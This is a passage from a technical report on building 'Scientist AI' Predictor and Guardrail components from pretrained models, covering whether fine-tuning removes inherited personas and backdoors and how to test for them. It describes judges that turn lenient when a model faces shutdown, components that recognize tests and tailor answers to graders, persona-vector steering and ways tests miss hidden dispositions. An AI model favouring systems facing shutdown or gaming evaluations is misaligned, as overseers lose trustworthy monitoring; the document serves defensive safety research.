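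No published study appears to have tested inference-only fine-tuning directly. Such a study would take a pretrained model with a known persona or habit, train it only to match a posterior, and check whether the habit survives on queries that training did not cover. A small version could build on the random-number experiment of Hu and colleagues, in which GFlowNet training almost eliminated a language model's skew in picking random integers between 0 and 100. Researchers could ask the trained model for a number between 0 and 200, or for a story in which a character picks a number. If the model favored the same numbers as before training, the training had only masked the skew for one kind of request.

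### Comparing the studies

The studies differ in where the old behavior came from, how much fine-tuning followed, and how much of the network the fine-tuning could change.

| Study | Source of the old behavior | Later training | Weights trained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, stories | Pretraining | Fine-tuning to avoid twists | Probably all | Twists returned faster than a new model could learn them |
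| Wang and colleagues | Planted with 6,000 examples | About 120 examples | Unknown | Nearly gone on general questions |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Planted with insecure code | Up to 10,000 examples | Unknown | Returned with code-related cues |
| *gpt-oss-20b-base* | Chat and reasoning training | A small adapter | 0.3% | Absent when continuing ordinary text |
| Lee and colleagues, old weights | Pretraining | Matching a clean model | All | Returned quickly with retraining |
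| Lee and colleagues, new weights | None in the new network | Matching the same clean model | All, from random values | Returned no faster than in the clean model |

The share of weights trained explains little about whether earlier behavior survives. An adapter with 0.3% of the parameters was enough to hide OpenAI's reasoning training, while retraining every weight did not erase Korean. The source of the behavior seems to matter more. Later training easily suppressed behavior that came from brief fine-tuning but left traces of behavior that came from pretraining. However, the studies used different tests. Only some checked whether retraining or cues would bring the behavior back, and the most optimistic results come from studies that mainly asked general questions.

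A Scientist AI component built from a base model resembles the less encouraging cases in one important way, since its personas come from pretraining on a vast amount of text. But nobody would be trying to restore the old behavior, and the component outputs a single number, which leaves much less room for a persona to show than a page of text does. The contextualized data could also be far larger than the datasets in these experiments.

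The Guardrail's queries are probably the greatest difficulty. Dubiński and colleagues found that hidden behavior returns when a prompt resembles the text the model learned it from. For a persona from pretraining, that text includes conversations, stories and arguments, and the Guardrail has to read conversations. The builder cannot keep such text out of deployment, so the fine-tuning data has to include many examples of it, paired with the right probabilities.

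### The builder's options

Fine-tuning with a light adapter such as LoRA takes little compute, but it gives the weakest grounds for claiming to have removed what earlier training put in. Taking the adapter away restores the old model. The adapter might still cancel a persona's influence everywhere, but only by overriding what is there. Using one is reasonable for a prototype, or for an Explainer whose proposals a neutral Predictor will judge.

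Full fine-tuning can change the old mechanism but isn't guaranteed to. The letter-counting experiment suggests that the builder can improve the odds by raising the learning rate toward a tenth of the pretraining value and by including many records on which the old habit gives the wrong answer. Such records would include conversations in which a friendly, reasonable-sounding character turns out to have been lying, and material on subjects where measurements contradicted respectable opinion. However, a higher learning rate may also damage the knowledge for which the builder chose a pretrained model.

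Long retraining on contextualized data extends this approach. If the spring comparison holds, what the Predictor learns in retraining becomes more durable as the contextualized corpus grows relative to the original one. Nobody knows how much retraining is enough, and as the amount grows, the compute required approaches that of training from random weights, which would avoid the problem. There is no direct evidence on whether an intermediate amount, perhaps a corpus a tenth the size of the original, would work.

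Distillation into a new network has the best experimental support as a way to remove what earlier training put in. The new network starts with random weights and learns to reproduce the fine-tuned model's outputs, so it can learn only what those outputs reveal. Lee and colleagues found that when they suppressed an ability in a model and then distilled it, the new network was much harder to retrain in that ability, in some cases nearly as hard as a model that had never seen the data. The result depended on how well they had suppressed the ability. One suppression method cut accuracy on the unwanted arithmetic to 1.3% and kept 80% accuracy on the rest. Another left 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted arithmetic and 62% on the rest, and distillation helped it less.

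They also tested a cheaper version that only partly resets the network before distillation:

new starting weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

α controls how much of the old network survives, and β, the scale of the noise, matters less. An α of 0.2 made relearning Korean noticeably slower, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computing power. On Gemma 2 2B, a real pretrained model, it made dangerous knowledge harder to recover but lowered general-knowledge scores by 4.88% on average. The researchers think the scores fell because they distilled on too little text, only 0.015% of the size of the original corpus.

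Lee and colleagues' students learned from a full set of next-token probabilities at every position, but a Predictor returns only one number per query, so a fresh student would need vastly more queries or a separate way to learn language. A partly reset student shares some of its teacher's weights, and subliminal learning seems to work best under that condition, so a complete reset is safer in that respect.

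The other complication is that the student learns to match the teacher's answers rather than the posterior. Its random start restores the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare at initialization, but it still copies any slant the teacher shows on the distillation queries. It probably does not pick up a slant that appears only on other queries, because it never sees those answers. Distillation is therefore most useful against the masked behavior that fine-tuning tends to leave behind, and it does not help with errors that fine-tuning failed to correct.

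For a Guardrail with serious responsibilities, it may be best to use the pretrained model only as a teacher. The builder would fine-tune it fully on contextualized data, distill it into a freshly initialized network and then discard it. This would cost a large fraction of what a pretraining run costs. A builder with that much money could instead train a network from random weights directly on contextualized data, and would need the teacher only if contextualizing enough text proved too expensive. A builder who can't afford either option has to keep the pretrained weights and rely on testing to find what fine-tuning failed to remove.

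## Testing a fine-tuned component for inherited dispositions

A systematic error on a few safety queries barely changes the training loss, so a low loss does not show that fine-tuning removed the dispositions a component inherited from its pretrained weights. A builder can instead compare the component with a control that cannot have inherited anything. Researchers developed most of the available methods on chat models, and there seem to be no published results for a component that outputs only probabilities.

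### Matched copies from four starting points

The builder trains four copies of the component on the same objective and the same contextualized data, starting one each from random, base, chat and reasoning-model weights. The last three sets of weights should be successive checkpoints of one model, such as OLMo 3, so that the builder can trace a difference between two copies to one stage of training.

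The randomly initialized copy is the control. It learns more slowly, so comparing the copies after the same number of training steps would confuse inherited dispositions with differences in how much the copies have learned. The builder therefore saves checkpoints throughout training and compares copies with equal loss on held-out queries, just as Predictors are compared within a loss band in the safety theorem. Copies with equal average loss can still make different errors. One might be weak on chemistry and another on manipulative conversations, so the builder should also match their loss on each subject.

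One run from each starting point is not enough, because otherwise identical runs can give different results. Suppose the tendency to agree with users, measured in log-odds, has a standard deviation of 0.05 across such runs (an invented figure). With five runs per starting point, the standard error of the difference between two starting points is 0.05 × √(2/5), or about 0.03. More test queries would not reduce this error, because they only make the measurement of each run more precise.

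The comparison can miss anything that all four copies share. Vetter and colleagues compared a misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same subject so that changes due to the subject would cancel out. Here, a slant that the rewriting model introduced into the contextualized data would cancel out too. Most builders could also afford a random start only at small scale, where emergent misalignment tends to be less severe than in larger models.

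A fifth copy helps the builder interpret tests that find no inherited habits. The builder plants a known habit in the base model, such as siding with the user, and then gives it the same fine-tuning. If the tests miss the planted habit, their failure to find one in the other copies is weak evidence that those copies have none.

### Paired queries about who benefits

Two queries can contain identical evidence and differ only in who gains from the answer. For example, both might include a laboratory's measurements of a water sample and the statement "The sample taken on 3 March contained more than 10 micrograms of lead per liter". A high reading would lead the city to shut down the AI system that runs the plant in one version and to drop a pump supplier in the other. According to the record, officials tossed a coin, after the laboratory had finished, to decide which contract the result would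 affect.

The coin is needed because who benefits could otherwise be evidence about the lead content. For example, if the AI system had collected the sample itself, a good Predictor should take into account the system's interest in the result. The question concerns a past date because releasing a forecast can change the future but not the lead content of an old sample. The posterior is therefore the same in both versions, and the correct shift is zero.

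Suppose the Predictor answers 3% when the AI system would lose its contract and 4% when the supplier would, a shift of 0.30 in log-odds. The builder should reverse the consequences in half of the pairs, so that a low estimate hurts the AI system. If the mere mention of AI lowers the estimate, it will do so in both halves, whereas a tendency to favor the AI system will lower the estimate in one half and raise it in the other.

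With 1,000 pairs and a standard deviation of 1.0 between shifts, the standard error of the average is 1.0/√1000, or about 0.03. An average shift of 0.10 is then 3.2 standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance about once in 600 tests. A comparison with the control copy is less precise because both averages have errors. The standard error of the difference is about 0.045, so a difference of 0.10 is only 2.2 standard errors from zero.

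An average shift of 0.10 moves a 10% risk to only 10.9%, which would rarely change the decision of a Guardrail with a threshold of 2. But the average would be the same if 5% of the pairs shifted by 2 and the rest didn't shift. The builder should therefore also count failures, defined in advance, for example as any shift above 1 in the AI system's favor.

If there are no failures in 3,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p for which (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, or about 0.1%. At that rate, a Guardrail that answers a million queries could fail about 1,000 times. The bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real queries. If the 3,000 trials are 100 scenarios with 30 rewordings each, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, for which the bound is about 3%.

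An Explainer needs a different measure, such as the share of its proposed explanations that favor the beneficiary. If that share is near 30% and each version makes 1,000 proposals, the standard error of the difference between versions is about 2 percentage points, so a rise to 36% would be detectable.

### A similar experiment on AI judges

The closest published experiment is *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models that judge whether other models' responses are safe. The judges scored the same 1,520 responses under instructions that differed only in the consequences they described. The baseline instructions mentioned no consequences. The others said either that low scores would lead to the evaluated model's retraining or permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its deployment to millions of users. Three judges made 18,240 judgments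 in total.

The largest and most consistent changes were on subtly harmful responses. The table gives the percentage of these responses that each judge labeled unsafe, for 150 prompts from a standard set of harmful requests.

| Judge | No consequence | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
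| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |

Gupta and colleagues expected the prospect of deployment to make the judges stricter, and they call the opposite result a paradox. However, a lenient verdict helps the evaluated model under all three conditions, so the result could come from a judge that sides with the model or from one that becomes milder whenever stakes are mentioned. Telling these apart requires a condition in which a lenient verdict hurts the evaluated model, as in the reversed pairs. The baseline instructions were also shorter than the others, so adding an unrelated sentence of the same length would help control for that difference.

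A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in any of DeepSeek-R1's 4,560 written chains of reasoning under the three conditions. A builder therefore should not expect an Explainer's statements to reveal this kind of bias. The evidence for the shifts is moderate. They averaged only 2 to 4 percentage points, and the researchers had only safe-or-unsafe verdicts, which hide smaller changes in confidence. A Predictor's numerical answers would make the same test much more sensitive.

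Some of the shifts may be noise. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an identical setup and found that 21.2% of an AI judge's verdicts on individual prompts changed, although the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. It compared two almost evenly matched models, so the rate is probably lower for less evenly matched models. A Predictor that answers directly should return nearly the same number each time, but averaging over the Explainer's random proposals adds variation. The builder should run one version of each query twice and report the shift between those runs beside the shift between versions.

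### When the component recognizes the test

The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it cannot detect that it has already seen the other query in a pair. It could still respond to the style of a test. Sentences about who benefits are rare in ordinary records, and a component disposed to tailor its answers to graders might give careful estimates whenever a query contains one.

To make tests harder for the Predictor to recognize, the builder can take real queries from deployment logs and change a single detail in each. The builder can then train a separate classifier to tell the altered queries from the originals. If the classifier succeeds, the Predictor may be able to as well, so a test that finds no inherited dispositions is weaker evidence that there are none. Even if the classifier fails, the Predictor could be better at spotting tests.

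### A forecast that always comes true

A Predictor has the most freedom to steer when several answers are equally accurate. Bengio and colleagues describe a toy world in which a counter moves one step right or left at a time. If the system releases a forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right, the actual chance of that step equals the forecast. Every forecast in that range is correct, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one.

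The example illustrates the formal version of consequence invariance. The toy world is symmetric about position 0, so a Predictor that gives 60% for a step to the right at position 3 must give 40% for a step to the right at position −3. The table shows invented forecasts for three Predictors.

| Tendency | Forecast of "right" at −3 | Forecast of "right" at 3 | Meets the mirror rule |
|---|---|---|---|
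| None | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Steers toward 5 | 60% | 60% | No |
| Steers toward 0 | 60% | 40% | Yes |

A builder could run this as a test, but a Predictor that steers the counter toward 0 would pass, because 0 is its own mirror image (last row). Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not consider formal invariance a practical test of a Predictor's outputs in general. Demonstrating a violation requires an exact symmetry that swaps the relevant outcomes, and real situations rarely have one.

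### Minimal pairs for factual syntax

In Remark 4.12 of the July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose minimal pairs for a different purpose, to check whether factual syntax carries its intended meaning. A minimal pair is two queries that differ in one respect. They suggest comparing a claim in factual syntax with a record that someone made the claim, comparing paraphrases and translations, and checking contradictions and entailments. They would also test subjects where the training data consist mostly of people's claims, and inspect samples from the Explainer.

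These checks might catch a Predictor that estimates what careful writers would say. In the earlier fraud example, such a Predictor gave the accusation a probability of 5% when the evidence supported 40%. Careful writers also rarely declare that no fraud took place, so the Predictor might give the negation only 60%. The two probabilities would then sum to 65% instead of 100%, which would reveal the error.

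However, training on consistency could push the negation up to 95%. The two probabilities would then sum to 100%, and the Predictor would give the same answer in every paraphrase and translation, but the 5% would still be wrong. A more informative pair of queries would differ only in whether they include a measurement that contradicts respectable opinion. The builder would check whether the estimate moves as far as Bayes' rule requires. This test needs cases where the builder knows the right answer, and those are scarcest in the subjects that matter most to a Guardrail, such as hidden intentions.

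### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. *Persona Matters* (2026) describes how researchers following their method extract one from a chat model:

1. They write five instructions that encourage the trait and five that encourage its opposite, and have the model answer 20 questions under each.
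2. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the intended trait and how coherent it is. The researchers keep answers that score at least 50 on both.
3. They record the model's activity at one layer and average it over the words of each answer.
4. They subtract the average for the opposite trait from the average for the trait. The result is the persona vector.

Researchers can measure the trait in any new activity by taking the component along this vector. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that they also used the vectors to identify training data that would give a model a particular persona. Researchers can also steer a model as it runs by adding a multiple of the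 vector to its activity, which strengthens the trait, or subtracting one, which weakens it.

A builder needs to know whether a vector from the starting model still works after fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested this on OLMo 3 in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, using the traits evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. A base model does not reliably follow instructions about its character, so they had it continue descriptions of a person named Alex. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from the base model still steered the model after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, but preference training noticeably weakened the effect for some traits.

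A fine-tuned Predictor will probably still contain the pretrained model's directions, and it should keep some of them because it has to recognize manipulators. Finding such a direction is therefore not evidence of a problem. High activity along it while the Predictor reads a manipulative conversation is not good evidence either, because recognizing a manipulator and siding with one could produce the same activity.

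Steering is a better test because it shows whether a trait's direction affects the answer. The builder extracts a sycophancy vector from the starting model, adds it to the fine-tuned Predictor at increasing strengths, and measures how far the estimates move toward the user's claims. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used a similar method for 53 traits in models with public weights, with strengths from 0 to 2.5. If adding the vector at low strength moves the Predictor's estimates much more than adding a random vector of the same length, the old trait can still influence them.

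Researchers using persona vectors have run into several problems that could mislead a builder:

- The control with a random start does not share the starting model's internal coordinates, so the vector has no meaning there. A new vector requires a model that writes coherent text, which a Predictor trained from scratch may never do. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could not extract vectors from the earliest checkpoints for this reason.
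- The reading can move the wrong way. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning with LoRA moved Qwen2.5 models toward a misaligned persona's direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a fully fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters still gave misaligned answers 21.4% of the time in such an experiment.
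- Pushing a model away from a bad persona during training can backfire. The same paper describes a full fine-tuning run in which this raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 24% to about 51%.
- Some traits are harder to measure than others. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), readings generally rose with the level of a trait that the researchers asked for, but the relation was weak for hallucination.

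A builder should first check each vector on the starting model, where its effect is easy to observe. A lower reading after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the disposition has weakened unless the answers to the paired queries also improve.

### Brief retraining

The relearning test that revealed surviving abilities in story-writing and bilingual models can be adapted to a Predictor. The builder could copy the Predictor, briefly train the copy on answers that favor the user's opinion, and count the training steps it takes to reach a set level of agreement with the user. The builder would do the same with the control and then discard both copies.

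A pretrained network may learn almost anything faster than the control, so the builder also needs to train both networks on a habit that neither has had. For example, the builder could train them to raise their estimates whenever a record is dated on a Tuesday. The figures in this table are invented.

| Starting weights | Steps to learn agreement with users | Steps to learn the Tuesday habit |
|---|---|---|
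| Pretrained | 40 | 90 |
| Random | 200 | 210 |

The pretrained network learns to agree five times as fast as the control, but it also learns the Tuesday habit 2.3 times as fast, so only the remaining factor of about 2.1 is evidence that a habit of agreeing survived.

Even that factor may not reflect an inherited disposition, because a Predictor should know what flattery looks like and could use that knowledge to learn to flatter quickly. The test is therefore better at comparing two ways of fine-tuning the same base model, since both copies start with the same knowledge. It can also miss a habit, because the builder has to guess which habit to try to bring back. Long retraining also hides the difference, since the control eventually catches up.

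### Searching within loss bands

These tests examine particular networks, but the safety theorem depends on R_shell, the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band at initialization. Remark 5.29 of the July 2026 paper describes a way to try to refute a claim that this share is small. Researchers would use independent random initializations to estimate which losses are common before training, and independent training runs to see which losses training reaches. They would then search narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors, especially the bands where training runs concentrate. Finding many in one band would refute the claim.

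Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finding no dangerous networks in a sample would not confirm their estimate of how rare such networks are. If 3,000 independent networks include no dangerous one, the upper bound on the share is again about 0.1%, far above their illustrative estimate of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ for the mental-health example. Running 3,000 queries on one network takes little compute, but training 3,000 networks is realistic only at very small scale. The paper mentions methods from statistical physics for estimating how many networks have a given loss, and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each training step so that a network explores many settings of its weights.

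This search must be adapted when training starts from a pretrained network. The starting networks would be checkpoints from separate pretraining runs, or copies of one checkpoint with small random changes. The builder would need separate runs to estimate how often pretraining itself produces a dangerous network, but could still learn something useful about the weights that will be deployed by searching around one checkpoint.

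The paper also proposes a diagnostic for what training adds. Researchers would compare Predictors with similar loss and check whether quantities available to the optimizer, such as gradients and remaining errors, predict which ones are dangerous. If they do, training could accidentally make dangerous Predictors more likely. Researchers would have to label the dangerous Predictors using a proxy, such as failures on simulated conversations, because whether a Predictor is dangerous depends on a whole deployment judged by the exact posterior, which nobody can compute. The diagnostic would miss any danger that the proxy does not capture.

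### What a pass establishes

A component that passes all of these tests did not differ detectably from a control, or from the correct answer, on the cases tried. This is useful evidence against common habits such as agreeing with users, which should show up in answers to many ordinary queries, but much weaker evidence against a goal that rarely affects answers.

Suppose a disposition changes the answer to one query in 100,000. The chance that it appears in 3,000 random trials is about 3%. It could still do harm, because an agent could find it by submitting many proposals. Testing should therefore include adversarial search, in which people or other models look for failures. The rule for 3,000 trials does not apply to such a search, because the queries are not a random sample, and a search may find nothing because it was done poorly.

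Testers also have to guess what the component might favor. A test pair that varies whether an AI system benefits will not reveal a preference for a political party or for forecasts that sound conventional. The control can pass or fail for the same reason as the component, for example if both learned from slanted data. A component that behaves well because it recognizes tests will produce the same results as one that has no such preferences.

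A failure should therefore count for more than a pass. A shift that persists across reversed pairs and reruns is good evidence of a problem, whatever its cause, and gives the builder a reason to retrain or choose different starting weights. After a pass, the builder should keep the threshold conservative and continue running paired queries on real traffic, because new kinds of conversation will appear that earlier tests did not cover.
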